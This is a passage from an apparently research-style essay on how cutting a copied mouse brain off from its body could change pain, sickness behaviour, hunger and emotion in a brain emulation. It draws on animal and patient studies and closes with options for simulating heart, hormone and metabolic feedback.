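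### The neurons responsible for sickness behaviour

Recent experiments avoid this problem by leaving the immune response alone and changing the neurons that respond to it. Ilanges, Shiao and colleagues (2022), in *Brainstem ADCYAP1+ neurons control multiple aspects of sickness behaviour*, looked for neurons that became active soon after an injection of LPS. They found many in two adjoining parts of the brainstem: the nucleus tractus solitarius, which receives signals from the vagus nerve, and the area postrema, where the blood-brain barrier is leaky enough for neurons to detect substances in the blood.

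The team used genetically modified mice in which neurons active during the illness began to make an artificial receptor. Three weeks later, long after the mice had recovered, the team could reactivate those neurons with a second drug. Seven mice with reactivated neurons ate about 0.05 grams over the next 12 hours, compared with 3.1 grams for eight controls. The seven mice also drank little, hardly moved, and cooled to about 33°C.

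The team then narrowed the search to neurons that make the signalling molecule ADCYAP1. In mice given LPS, inhibiting these cells increased food intake over 12 hours from 0.04 to 1.35 grams. This was slightly less than half of what the healthy controls ate in the reactivation experiment, so other neurons must contribute to the loss of appetite. Inhibiting the cells also restored some drinking and movement, but it did not change the effect of LPS on temperature.

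Osterhout, Kapoor and colleagues (2022), in *A Preoptic Neuronal Population Controls Fever and Appetite During Sickness*, found nearly the opposite pattern in the hypothalamus. They identified a group of preoptic neurons near another leaky part of the barrier that are activated by LPS. When they destroyed these neurons with a targeted toxin, LPS no longer caused fever and the mice no longer chose a warmer place, but the mice still lost their appetite and moved less.

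| Effect of LPS | Brainstem ADCYAP1 neurons inhibited | Preoptic neurons destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Change in body temperature | Still present | Absent |
| Seeking warmth | Not reported | Absent |
| Eating less | Much weaker | Still present |
| Drinking less | Much weaker | Not reported |
| Moving less | Much weaker | Still present |

Osterhout's mice developed a fever, but the mice studied by Ilanges's team got colder. The fall in temperature was larger at higher doses of LPS, so the mice in one laboratory may have been sicker than those in the other.

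In brain slices, interleukin-1β and prostaglandin E2 made Osterhout's preoptic neurons easier to excite and able to fire faster. Much of the signal came from non-neuronal cells, including those in blood vessel walls and in the lining of the brain's fluid-filled spaces. If an emulation modelled only neurons, adding cytokines to a simulated bloodstream would do little, because these intermediate cells would be missing.

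*Prolonged activation of EP3 receptor-expressing preoptic neurons underlies torpor responses* describes other preoptic neurons that cause fever when inhibited and lower body temperature when stimulated. If missing inputs left these neurons too quiet in an emulation, the emulated brain might send commands for a fever without any infection.

The same could happen with the other symptoms. When Ilanges's team activated the ADCYAP1 neurons, the mice became lethargic and stopped eating, but their levels of three major cytokines did not change. An emulation copied from a mouse would contain these neurons, so incorrect input to the brainstem might put it into a state like illness.

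If the neurons received no such input, losing immune signals would probably reduce pain and distress. The reduction would be small in a healthy animal, which has few of these signals, and larger in one with an infection or a fresh wound. The evidence is strong for fever and loss of appetite, where experimenters have both activated and blocked the neurons. The evidence for heightened pain is moderate and comes mainly from the older vagus experiments. Osterhout and Ilanges did not measure pain or social withdrawal in the tests described here, and a mouse that eats normally may still feel ill.

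### Hunger suppresses lasting pain

Hunger can relieve some kinds of pain. Alhadeff and colleagues (2018) tested this in mice with the formalin test, in which experimenters inject an irritant into a paw. The mouse licks the paw for a few minutes because the chemical excites nociceptors directly. After a pause, it starts licking again as the tissue becomes inflamed. Hungry mice licked much less during the inflammatory phase, but they responded normally to acute pain.

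Hunger also seemed to reduce the unpleasantness of the inflammatory pain. According to Neuroscience News' *Being Hungry Turns Off Perception of Chronic Pain* (2018), hungry mice did not avoid a place they had learned to associate with the pain. Avoidance is better evidence about feeling than licking is, since a hungry mouse might lick less just because it is busy looking for food.

Hunger reduces inflammatory pain through AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus, which become active when an animal needs food. Alhadeff's team activated different branches of these cells and found that only the branch to the parabrachial complex, which involves about 300 neurons, reduced inflammatory pain. Activating it in mice that had not gone without food reduced this pain as much as hunger or a painkiller did. The neurons release neuropeptide Y, which acts on cells in the parabrachial complex through the Y1 receptor.

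This arrangement makes sense for survival. A starving mouse with a sore paw still has to find food, so it helps if the soreness fades, but quick responses to new injuries remain useful.

In *The analgesic effect of refeeding on acute and chronic inflammatory pain*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) confirmed the main result in another laboratory. A 24-hour fast reduced pain behaviour only in the second phase of the formalin test. But two hours of eating after the fast also reduced pain, and so did eating agar, a calorie-free jelly. Relief therefore doesn't depend only on hunger, and the act of eating or a full stomach may also reduce pain.

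Hunger can also reduce inflammation in the injured tissue, partly through signals the brain sends along the vagus nerve. This reduction may account for some of the pain relief in fasting mice. It can't fully explain why activating the branch to the parabrachial complex relieved pain, unless that branch also reduced the inflammation.

The same laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania later studied the parabrachial cells with Y1 receptors. Penn Today reports that these cells kept firing steadily during lasting pain, even after outward signs of pain had faded, and that thirst and fear can reduce lasting pain as hunger does. Its preprint, *A parabrachial hub for the prioritization of survival behavior*, adds that the cells' activity predicted how the animals coped with an injury. J. Nicholas Betley, who led the research, hopes to use this activity as a biomarker for chronic pain. An observer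 could look for the same activity in an emulation that includes the brainstem.

The effect of losing hunger signals on an emulation depends on how active its AgRP neurons would be without them. If they were silent, the emulation would lack the pain relief that hunger normally provides. If they were constantly active, it might have weaker lasting pain than a mouse but a normal response to sudden injury. There is strong evidence that hunger relieves inflammatory pain, but no direct evidence about how AgRP neurons would behave without a body.

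### Mice without leptin

Fat cells release the hormone leptin into the blood, and animals with more fat usually produce more of it. Leptin inhibits AgRP neurons, so a sharp fall in leptin signals starvation.

Mice of the ob/ob strain cannot make working leptin. *Leptin deficiency-caused behavioral change* describes them as constantly hungry and always searching for food, so they become very fat at a young age. They also showed more anxiety-related behaviour than normal mice, in both sexes and at every age tested.

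A brain-only emulation would have no fat cells, so its brain would receive no leptin either. Unless the loss of other signals counteracted this, it would probably have a hunger that nothing could satisfy. Hunger is unpleasant in itself, even though it might reduce the emulation's lasting pain.

Leptin also affects behaviour that researchers associate with depression. *The role of leptin in the control of insulin-glucose axis* reports that ob/ob mice are more passive than normal mice in the forced swim test, which measures how long a mouse floats without struggling in water it can't leave. Leptin injections made them less passive. The test is a doubtful measure of mood in these obese mice, which may float more easily and tire sooner. But leptin had a similar effect in normal mice, so body fat can't be the whole explanation.

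Evidence from people is weaker. *Leptin in depression* cites a meta-analysis that found no significant link between leptin levels in the blood and a diagnosis of major depression. But the people in those studies had leptin, and some may have had brains that responded to it poorly, so we can't conclude much from this about people with no leptin. After doctors gave leptin to three adults born unable to make it, the patients lost a great deal of weight and gained grey matter in several brain regions, including the anterior cingulate cortex, but three people are too few to show an effect on mood.

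All of these mice and patients lacked leptin from birth. An emulation copied from an adult mouse would have a brain that developed with leptin and then suddenly lost it, which could have milder or more severe effects. Replacing leptin changes the behaviour of adult ob/ob mice, which suggests that at least part of leptin's effect on mood doesn't depend on early development.

Losing leptin should therefore increase distress, through hunger and perhaps through anxiety and low mood. The evidence is strong for hunger and moderate to weak for mood. Losing leptin should also reduce lasting pain, but this prediction combines results on leptin with results on AgRP neurons, and none of the experiments described here tested pain in mice without leptin.

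### Signals that override each other

An immune signal can reduce eating despite hunger. Ilanges and colleagues gave LPS to starved mice, to mice without leptin, and to mice whose AgRP neurons they had artificially activated. All three groups should have been very hungry, but LPS reduced their eating by about as much as in ordinary mice.

Suppose an emulation has no leptin and its AgRP neurons are constantly active. When it receives the nerve signals of an inflamed paw, its hunger partly suppresses the pain. If a modeller then adds realistic cytokines, the emulation should lose interest in food even though its AgRP neurons remain active. We don't know whether it would also lose the pain relief, because Ilanges's team measured eating in those mice and not pain. If it did, the more realistic blood chemistry would worsen its pain.

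## Patients and isolated brains cut off from the body

The experiments on the heart, gut and hormones mostly changed one signal at a time, but a brain-only emulation would lose all these signals at once. Injury, disease or brain surgery leaves some people closer to that state, and unlike mice, they can describe what they feel. Physiologists have also kept animal brains, or parts of them, working without most of the body. The table shows what each case has lost and kept.

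| Case | Body signals lost | Body signals that remain | Brain regions missing or cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete spinal cord injury at the neck | Nearly all nerve signals that travel through the cord from the trunk and limbs | Vagus nerve, head and face, hormones and other substances in the blood | None |
| Pure autonomic failure, a disease of the autonomic nerves | Changes in pulse, sweating and blood vessels in response to events | Heartbeat, muscles, skin, most hormones | None |
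| Locked-in syndrome, near-total paralysis in a conscious person | Feedback from voluntary movement | Internal organs, hormones, much of touch and pain | Pathways for movement in the brainstem |
| Rat heart-brainstem preparation | Gut, hind body, most hormones, often the lungs | Heart, pressure and oxygen sensors in the arteries | Forebrain |
| Isolated guinea-pig brain | All | None | None |
| Pig brains perfused after slaughter | All | None | None |
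| Surgically disconnected human cortex | All nerve signals from the body, except smell in some patients | Hormones and other substances in the blood | Brainstem, thalamus and the rest of the cortex |

### Spinal cord injury

The spinal cord carries most nerve signals between the brain and the body below the neck. An injury at or above the sixth thoracic segment, in the upper back, also disrupts the brain's control of the sympathetic nerves. *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution* notes that people with such injuries have low blood pressure interrupted by episodes of uncontrolled high blood pressure. The vagus nerve bypasses the spinal cord, so the brain still receives some signals from the heart, lungs and gut.

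If James was right, these people should feel less emotion, and those with higher injuries should lose the most. Hohmann (1966), in *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings*, tested this by interviewing 25 men, five at each of five levels of injury. Hohmann was a paraplegic psychologist who knew all the men. He asked each man to recall a strong emotional experience from before his injury and a similar one from after it, and to compare how the two felt. The table shows the answers for fear.

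| Level of injury | Much less fear | Less fear | No change | More fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neck | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper chest | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower chest | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower back | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Base of the spine | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Twenty of the men also reported less anger, and 24 reported less sexual excitement. One man said he now got "thinking mad, not shaking mad". He also said he hadn't felt afraid at all when he dropped a cigarette in bed where he couldn't reach it.

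Some men with lower injuries said that fear was probably as strong as before but passed sooner. Before his injury, one man needed two or three hours to calm down after a near miss in his car. Afterwards, he recovered as soon as he knew he was safe. Feedback from the organs might therefore do more to prolong fear than to start it. That would fit Cannon's objection that the organs respond too slowly to produce the first moment of an emotion.

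Another man, with a neck injury, still yelled and swore when he saw an injustice, because he had learned that people would otherwise take advantage of him. But he said his anger had lost its heat. Hohmann compares him with Sherrington's dogs, which seemed as angry as ever after surgery but couldn't report what they felt. If Hohmann is right, an emulation could send all the usual commands for an attack while feeling less anger than the original animal.

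Not every emotion weakened. Almost all the men, at every level of injury, said they were more likely to cry or feel a lump in the throat at farewells, church services or films. Hohmann suggests that they may have been mildly depressed, or that adjusting to their injuries had made them more aware of tender feelings.

The interviews have serious weaknesses. Half the men were comparing feelings at least 11 years apart, and some thought they had changed because they had matured. Hohmann had no comparison group and already expected to find a loss. The trend across injury levels is better evidence, because all the men had been injured and had grown older. But higher injuries also cause more paralysis. The three men who reported more fear were mainly afraid of falling.

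Chwalisz, Diener and Gallagher added comparison groups in a 1988 study and found much less loss of emotion than Hohmann had. In *Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings* (1991), Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues interviewed 37 patients as Hohmann had, but measured change differently. For each remembered experience, patients marked which statements on a list applied. Some described bodily sensations, such as shaky hands, and others described thoughts and urges, such as wanting comfort. The team scored experiences from before and after the injury separately.

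Among the 23 patients who could recall two comparable frights, the average score for thoughts and urges rose from 10.8 to 13.1, and the score for bodily sensations stayed at 7.6. Among the 32 who could recall two comparable experiences of anger, the score for thoughts and urges rose from 14.8 to 16.7, but this increase was not statistically significant.

The anger result is still compatible with a small loss. The average rise was 1.9 points with a t statistic of 1.24, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points (1.9 ÷ 1.24). The 95 percent confidence interval, about two standard errors either side of the average, runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 5. A fall of 1.2 points would be about 8 percent of the original score, far less than the loss many of Hohmann's men described.

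The two studies may have measured partly different things, since someone whose anger has become "thinking mad" could mark just as many statements about thoughts and urges as before. But Bermond and colleagues also asked directly about the intensity of feeling, and 14 of 36 patients said their anger had become stronger, 5 said weaker and 17 saw no change. Patients with neck injuries scored in the direction of greater excitability on 16 of the 20 emotion scales. Fear lasted slightly less time in the whole group, as some of Hohmann's men had reported, but the difference was far from significant.

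Bermond's patients also relied on memory, and some had partial injuries that left them with more bodily feedback. Life after a spinal injury may give people more to fear and resent, which could offset a real loss of feeling. The unchanged score for bodily sensations is surprising, though patients with higher injuries reported fewer such sensations when afraid. The remaining sensations could come from the head, the vagus nerve or the brain's maps of the body.

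*Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) describes a later experiment in which people with complete spinal cord injuries recognised emotional faces normally but had trouble assessing their own emotional response to frightening and angry scenes. This result is closer to Hohmann's findings than to Bermond's. Overall, the evidence suggests that emotion survives the loss of signals through the spinal cord, perhaps with less bodily feeling, but how much it weakens, if at all, is disputed.

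None of these studies measured pain. But many people with complete spinal injuries have lasting pain in parts of the body where they can't feel touch, similar to phantom limb pain.

### Pure autonomic failure

In pure autonomic failure, the autonomic nerves outside the brain and spinal cord degenerate, usually starting in middle age. Patients' hearts still beat, but they don't speed up normally when the patients are frightened. This is like giving an emulation a constant heartbeat that its commands can't change, except that the patients also have hormones, working muscles and ordinary sensation in the skin.

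*Neuroanatomical basis for first- and second-order representations of bodily states* (2001) reports brain scans of these patients during tasks that normally produce bodily arousal. Their brain activity differed from that of healthy people in the dorsal pons, a part of the brainstem, regardless of the task, and in the cingulate and medial parietal cortex only in some conditions. Their emotional responses were also subtly impaired.

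Critchley, Mathias and Dolan (2002), who had carried out the earlier scans, studied how such patients learn to associate a stimulus with a threat. In healthy people, the amygdala became more active during this learning whether or not they consciously saw the stimulus, while insula activity depended on whether they saw it. Both regions responded less in the patients. Hsueh's mouse experiment provides complementary evidence, since pacing the animals' hearts made the insula more active.

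Scans of this kind usually measure blood flow, and people with autonomic failure regulate their blood pressure poorly, so part of the difference could come from their circulation. The same caution applies to *Reduced perfusion in the anterior cingulate cortex* (2009), which found lower blood flow in a region involved in emotion and pain. Reduced activity in the amygdala or insula also doesn't show how much less fear a patient feels.

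In *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004), patients did as well as healthy people on a gambling task that requires learning from wins and losses, on recognising emotional faces and on understanding other people's thoughts. They did worse only on a test of attributing emotions. This deficit wasn't specific to any one emotion, and the researchers say it needs further validation.

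These results count against the strong form of James's theory, in which there is no emotion without bodily change. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which changes in the organs add something to feeling. Many of the tests measured judgement and social skill, and a person could pass them while feeling less than before.

### Locked-in syndrome

Locked-in syndrome usually follows a stroke in the front of the pons. The person is conscious but can't speak or move, apart from blinking or moving their eyes up and down. Most feedback from the organs remains, so the condition is better evidence about losing the ability to act than about losing interoception. It is still relevant to an emulation that can't move or cry out.

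In *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) used a questionnaire to ask 168 members of a French patients' association to rate their wellbeing from −5, for the worst period of their life, to +5, for the best period before the stroke. Of the 65 who gave usable answers, 47 gave a score of zero or higher, which the team counted as happy, and their median was +3. The other 18 gave negative scores, with a median of −4.

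The true proportion of unhappy patients may be higher. Almost half of those invited didn't reply, and another 26, who had more physical pain than the people in the final sample, left out essential answers. Caregivers helped patients respond, which could have discouraged complaints. Many of the 65 had also recovered some movement or speech, so they were no longer completely locked in.

Bruno's team found that people who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy. They may have adapted, or unhappy patients may have died sooner. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015) found some support for adaptation in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, for which they surveyed the same 39 patients twice, six years apart. Nearly 75 percent reported a stable or improved quality of life, according to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*.

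Pain can easily go unnoticed in these patients. In *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 patients reported pain, and most of those said they didn't communicate it to clinical staff. Observers can also overestimate how badly patients are doing. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) cites studies in which patients rated their quality of life more highly than caregivers and relatives assumed. Someone observing an emulation with no means of expression could make either mistake, and a mouse emulation couldn't correct it.

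### A rat's heart and brainstem

In the working heart-brainstem preparation, physiologists keep a rat's brainstem and heart working after removing the forebrain. *Quipazine Elicits Swallowing in the Arterially Perfused Rat Preparation* describes the method:

1. The experimenters anaesthetise a young rat deeply, until it no longer responds to a hard pinch.
2. They cut away the body below the diaphragm and remove the brain in front of the colliculi, two pairs of bumps on the top of the midbrain.
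3. They cool what remains in artificial brain fluid and remove the skin and lungs, but leave the heart.
4. They pump oxygenated fluid through the arteries to keep the tissue alive.

The fluid is much simpler than blood. In *Temporal Profile and Mechanisms of the Prompt Sympathoexcitation following Coronary Ligation*, it was at 31°C and contained salts, glucose and a substance that helps keep water inside the vessels. The experimenters added no corticosterone, leptin or cytokines.

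The brainstem still regulates the organs. Pickering and Paton (2006), in *A decerebrate, artificially-perfused in situ preparation of rat*, extended the method to keep the limbs, tail and pelvic organs. The animal's nerves produced a normal breathing rhythm. Electrodes on the sympathetic nerves to the heart, kidneys and adrenal glands recorded signals that rose and fell with this rhythm. Stimulating the tail, hind legs, bladder or pressure sensors in the arteries produced reflexes. Pickering and Paton recommend the preparation for studying nociception.

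In the coronary experiment, the experimenters tied off an artery that supplies the heart muscle, cutting off blood flow as a blockage does in a heart attack. This would be painful in a person. Sympathetic activity rose promptly, although the preparation had no cortex, amygdala, insula or thalamus. On most accounts it therefore couldn't feel pain, yet it produced the command for a faster pulse. Someone who saw a burst of sympathetic commands in an emulation would need evidence from other brain regions before inferring pain.

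Solms's account makes the inference less secure. A cut in front of the colliculi leaves much of the midbrain in place, including the periaqueductal grey, which he thinks selects the need that an animal feels. Experimenters also use the preparation without anaesthetic. In the coronary study, they stopped the anaesthetic before they chilled the tissue and removed the forebrain. They can also paralyse the muscles with a drug, which prevents movements that might be taken as signs of distress. The French swallowing team regarded its experiments as post-mortem and exempt from official approval. That judgement is reasonable if feeling requires the forebrain, but doubtful if Solms is right.

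The heart-brainstem preparation can't release corticosterone, because it has no hypothalamus, pituitary or adrenal glands. In *An in situ preparation for studying hypothalamic control of sympathetic activity*, Antunes, Yao and colleagues (2005) removed only the cortex in a version of this preparation, to test whether the hypothalamus could still regulate the sympathetic nerves. Preparations like these could help modellers check an emulation. The emulated brainstem would also receive no hormones, so its command signals might resemble recordings from a perfused rat more closely than those from a healthy one.

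### Isolated guinea-pig and pig brains

A whole brain can also work for a time with no other organs attached. In 1993 Mühlethaler, de Curtis and colleagues described how to remove the brain of an anaesthetised guinea pig and supply it with oxygenated fluid through its own arteries. For several hours, its neurons responded to electrical stimulation and passed signals between distant regions. In later experiments, researchers added carbachol, a drug that mimics acetylcholine, a transmitter involved in arousal, and fast rhythms appeared in a part of the cortex involved in memory.

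This isolated brain is the closest physical equivalent to a brain-only emulation, because it includes the brainstem and hypothalamus but has no heart, glands, gut or blood. It shows that losing the body doesn't immediately stop activity in the brain's circuits. But it offers almost no evidence about feeling, because it has no muscles with which to behave and researchers have used it mainly to study smell, memory circuits and epilepsy. They also have to handle and cool the brain while removing it, which could itself disrupt activity, apart from any effect of the missing organs.

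The best-known experiment on isolated brains restored much less. In 2019 Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues at Yale obtained the heads of 32 pigs from a slaughterhouse. Starting four hours after death, they pumped an oxygen-carrying fluid through the brains' blood vessels for six hours. Small vessels responded to drugs, cells used oxygen and glucose, and immune cells in the brain reacted to an inflammatory stimulus. Neurons could still fire in slices later cut from the brains.

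Electrodes on the surface of the pig brains detected no organised electrical activity across regions, so the brains showed no sign of consciousness. The four hours without oxygen and a drug in the fluid that suppresses firing may both have contributed. The missing bodies therefore can't explain the lack of activity, especially since guinea-pig brains without bodies remain active. The pig experiment is more useful as a warning about cell-level tests, because an emulation could accurately reproduce the metabolism and responses of individual neurons without reproducing the activity of a working brain.

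### Human cortex that sleeps while the patient is awake

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy in children by disconnecting the diseased part of the cortex, which can be an entire hemisphere. They leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply intact but cut its connections to the brainstem, the thalamus and the other hemisphere. The child remains conscious through the connected hemisphere and can't report anything that happens in the isolated one.

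Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, examined scalp electrode recordings from ten such children, taken while they were awake, before surgery and between about six months and three years afterwards. Surgeons disconnected an entire hemisphere in seven of the children and a large region at the back and side of one hemisphere in the other three. The team excluded stretches of recording with epileptic discharges.

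After surgery, the isolated cortex produced large waves slower than two cycles per second, as the cortex does in deep sleep. The team also measured the spectral exponent, which describes how steeply the strength of brain waves falls as their frequency rises:

power = constant × frequency^exponent

Doubling the frequency divides the power by four when the exponent is −2 and by eight when it is −3. The exponent usually becomes more negative as people lose consciousness, because slow waves make up more of the signal. It became more negative in the isolated cortex of all ten children. When Colombo's team compared the results with recordings from 44 healthy children, the isolated cortex fell between the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep, and the connected hemisphere was closest to wakefulness.

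The connected hemisphere had also lost its links to the other side, but its activity didn't slow significantly. The slow waves are therefore more likely to come from losing input from the brainstem and thalamus than from losing input from other cortex. The isolated cortex also lacked spindles, short bursts of faster waves that the thalamus helps generate in normal sleep, and its slow waves were smaller and longer than a sleeping child's.

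Colombo and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with absent or reduced awareness, but they are cautious because some people report dreams when woken from deep sleep, and some people with the genetic condition Angelman syndrome are conscious despite prominent slow waves. Electrodes on the scalp could also miss a small active area. Earlier brain scans had found that networks in the disconnected hemisphere still worked together, and one team suggested that the hemisphere might be an "island of awareness". But the same networks can persist under anaesthesia and in coma, so their survival is weak evidence of experience.

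The operation removes signals from the organs together with the brainstem's arousal signals, so these findings don't show that cortex needs a body to stay awake. Experiments on cats in the 1930s come closer to separating the two effects. The physiologist Frédéric Bremer found that a cat's brain still alternated between sleep and waking after he cut it off from the spinal cord, but that a cut through the midbrain left the forebrain in a sleep-like state. The first cut spared the vagus and the other nerves that enter the brain directly, so some body signals remained.

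The slow waves are most relevant to emulations of the cortex alone, such as the model of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku. If such a model were accurate, it should drift towards slow waves unless the modeller supplied artificial signals to replace the missing arousal signals. An emulation of the whole brain would include the arousal cells, so its cortex could stay awake if those cells kept firing without input from the body.

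### Losing a body and never having one

Everyone in these studies had a brain connected to their body before the injury, illness or surgery. The men in Hohmann's study remembered how fear had felt, and one had learned when shouting was useful. *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* suggests that established habits and the brain's "as if" representations of the body may protect people who develop autonomic failure late in life. A person who had never had normal autonomic responses might not have learned to connect a racing heart with danger, or a full stomach with safety.

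An emulation copied from an adult mouse would resemble the patients in this respect, because it would inherit what the mouse had learned with its body. The results from patients with spinal injury and autonomic failure therefore give some reason to expect that it could still have emotions, if software can feel at all. The evidence is weaker for an emulation that loses hormones, the vagus nerve and its heartbeat together, because the patients kept at least some of these.

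The patients also had time to adapt. Most of Hohmann's men had lived with their injuries for years, and Bruno and colleagues say that wellbeing in locked-in syndrome may take up to a year to stabilize. A copied brain would lose its whole body the moment the program started. If experimenters repeatedly restarted it from the same saved state, as they might to repeat a test exactly, every run would begin with that loss, and the emulation would never have months to adapt, as the patients did.

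The patients are a poorer guide to an emulation grown from general rules of brain development and never connected to a body. Colombo and colleagues draw a similar distinction between the disconnected human cortex and organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. The cortex developed in contact with a body and the outside world, so some arguments against consciousness in organoids don't apply to it. Those arguments could apply to an emulation grown without a body.

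## Adding a simulated heart, adrenal axis and metabolism

A modeller who copies a mouse's brain has to decide what will replace the signals that its organs used to send. There are four options:

- Send nothing, so that the nerve fibres and hormone receptors that served the organ receive no input.
- Hold the signal constant, for example at the pulse and corticosterone level of a resting mouse.
- Replay a recording from a living mouse.
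- Close the loop with a model of the organ, which takes the brain's commands, calculates what the organ would do and sends the result back.

Sending the emulated brain no bodily signals is the usual choice, probably because it takes no work. Closing the loop takes the most work, but it is the only option in which the brain's commands change the signals it receives.

### Silent pressure sensors and missing leptin

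Giving an emulated brain no input from a missing organ can still affect it, because the absence of a signal can carry information. *Modeling the Afferent Dynamics of the Baroreflex Control System* (Mahdi, Sturdy and colleagues, 2013) describes how baroreceptors in the arteries fire more as blood pressure rises and stop when it is below a threshold. The brainstem therefore receives the same input when the arteries are missing as when blood pressure collapses. It normally responds to a collapse by speeding up the heart and narrowing the blood vessels.

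Rats respond in much this way when surgeons cut the baroreceptor nerves. *Patterns of cardiovascular variability after long-term sino-aortic denervation in unanesthetized adult rats* (Radaelli, Mancia and colleagues, 2019) compared 10 such rats with 33 intact ones. A day after the operation, the average interval between heartbeats was 145 milliseconds (about 414 beats per minute), compared with 171 milliseconds (about 351 beats per minute) in the intact rats. By the third day, average blood pressure was 103 millimetres of mercury, compared with 95.

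Both averages were normal seven months later, but blood pressure variance was still more than five times that of intact rats. The variance of the intervals between beats fell to about a third of normal on the first day but was about three times normal after seven months. Someone using heart rate variability as a pain marker would therefore see opposite changes at different times, both caused by the same missing input.

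Average pressure may not always recover. *Activity-Dependent Neuroplastic Changes in Autonomic Circuitry Modulating Cardiovascular Control* reports that, in an eight-week experiment, pressure averaged 131 in inactive rats with cut nerves and 122 in inactive rats that had sham surgery. An emulation could recover only if it included whatever slow brain changes make recovery possible.

In *On the regulation of arterial blood pressure by an intracranial baroreceptor mechanism*, cutting the sensory nerves from the heart and lungs as well raised heart rate by an average of 65 beats per minute and blood pressure by 12 millimetres of mercury. The animals still responded almost normally when a drug lowered their blood pressure. The mechanism in the title is a possible pressure sensor inside the skull. A brain-only emulation would lack input from that sensor too, because its simulated neurons have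 no blood supply.

A lack of leptin has a similar effect on the brain's control of energy. According to *An unexpected role for the brain in the pathogenesis of diabetic ketoacidosis*, the brain responds to low leptin as if fuel stores were depleted, whatever their actual level. The brain then increases hunger and suppresses reproduction and the thyroid hormones that raise heat production. *Turn it off and on again* notes that mice without leptin become too cold in cool surroundings. Leaving leptin out of an emulation could therefore distort its temperature commands as well as its appetite.

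Silence is closer to neutral for signals that a healthy animal hardly sends, such as most of the immune signals that cause sickness behaviour.

### Constant and replayed signals

A constant signal at a normal level avoids these false emergencies, but a living body rarely sends the brain constant signals. In rats, for example, corticosterone rises and falls roughly once an hour during the active part of the day. *The Origin of Glucocorticoid Hormone Oscillations* (Walker, Spiga and colleagues, 2012) cites experiments in which replacing these pulses with a steady level led to abnormal gene activity and weaker responses to stress.

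A recording would restore the rhythm. *Corticosterone pattern-dependent glucocorticoid receptor binding and transcriptional regulation within the liver* describes a similar experiment in rats without adrenal glands. The experimenters infused corticosterone for 20 minutes of every hour, copying the pattern in intact rats at the time of day when the hormone is highest. Blood levels swung between about 64 and 374 nanograms per millilitre.

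But a replayed signal doesn't respond to events. If someone hurt one of these rats, its next hormone pulse would still arrive on schedule and at the usual size. A recording works best for an emulation when the recorded mouse and the emulation go through the same experiment, such as a loud noise after ten minutes. Even then, the recording no longer fits once the emulation reacts differently from the mouse.

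*Neuroprosthetic closed-loop strategy for sustained blood pressure reduction* shows how much this responsiveness can matter. Experimenters stimulated the spinal cords of six rats to lower their blood pressure. When a controller used feedback to keep adjusting the stimulation, blood pressure fell by a median of 5.6 millimetres of mercury. Stimulation of comparable intensity without feedback changed it by only 0.2. The feedback guided a device acting on the body, so the experiment is only an analogy for organs acting on a brain.

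### The stress axis in invented units

A simple calculation shows how each option could mislead an observer who uses the activity of CRH neurons as a sign of pain. Let u be the command from these neurons, S the drive they receive from the rest of the brain, and C the corticosterone that reaches them and restrains them:

u = S ÷ (1 + C)

In an intact animal, a stronger command produces more hormone. Suppose the hormone level C settles at the same number as the command u. Then u × (1 + u) = S, where S is the drive. If the drive is 2 at rest, the command settles at 1, because 1 × 2 = 2. If pain raises the drive to 6, the command settles at 2, because 2 × 3 = 6.

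| Corticosterone reaching the brain | Command at rest | Command in pain |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to the command (closed loop) | 1 | 2 |
| None | 2 | 6 |
| Constant at 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Replayed from an animal in pain, at 2 | 0.67 | 2 |

With no hormone, the command at rest is 2, the same as in an intact animal in pain. An observer using a cut-off from living mice would conclude that every resting emulation was in pain. With a constant hormone level, the resting command is correct, but pain looks worse than it should. The recording from an animal in pain produces the correct command only if the emulation is also in pain.

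The observer could reduce the error by comparing the emulation with its own resting level. But pain would still triple the command instead of doubling it, whether the hormone was absent or held constant. If overactive CRH neurons make the emulation feel worse, recalibrating the measurement won't change that.

The constant signal is more accurate over short periods. In an intact animal, the hormone takes minutes to rise, so C is still 1 when the pain begins and the command jumps to 3. The command then falls to 2 as the hormone builds up, whereas with constant hormone it stays at 3. Kim's mice without corticosterone fit this pattern fairly well, with a normal first response and too much activity between noises.

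The real errors could be much smaller than in this example. Walker, Terry and Lightman (2010), in *Origin of ultradian pulsatility in the hypothalamic–pituitary–adrenal axis*, assume that the hormone's rapid inhibition of CRH is unimportant, because the hormone acts mainly on the pituitary. If they are right, the command would depend much less on C, and the rows of the table would be closer together.

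### A heart and blood vessels

A modeller can simulate the feedback between brain and body without simulating every cell in every organ. Physiologists and drug companies have already built compact models of several organs for other purposes.

Morris, Rolf and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling hemodynamics regulation in rats and dogs*, built a model of blood pressure at AstraZeneca to help predict the side effects of drugs. It has 13 variables, including the firing rates of the baroreceptors and the autonomic nerves, heart rate, and the volume of blood pumped by each beat. The rat version has 43 parameters, apart from two for the daily rhythm. Its central equations are:

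blood pressure = heart rate × volume per beat × resistance of the blood vessels

heart rate = basal rate + a × sympathetic firing − b × parasympathetic firing + c × renin activity

Renin is an enzyme from the kidneys that helps to raise blood pressure, and a, b and c set the strength of each effect. A further equation turns blood pressure into baroreceptor firing, which is the signal that returns to the brain:

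firing = maximum rate ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (pressure − midpoint)))

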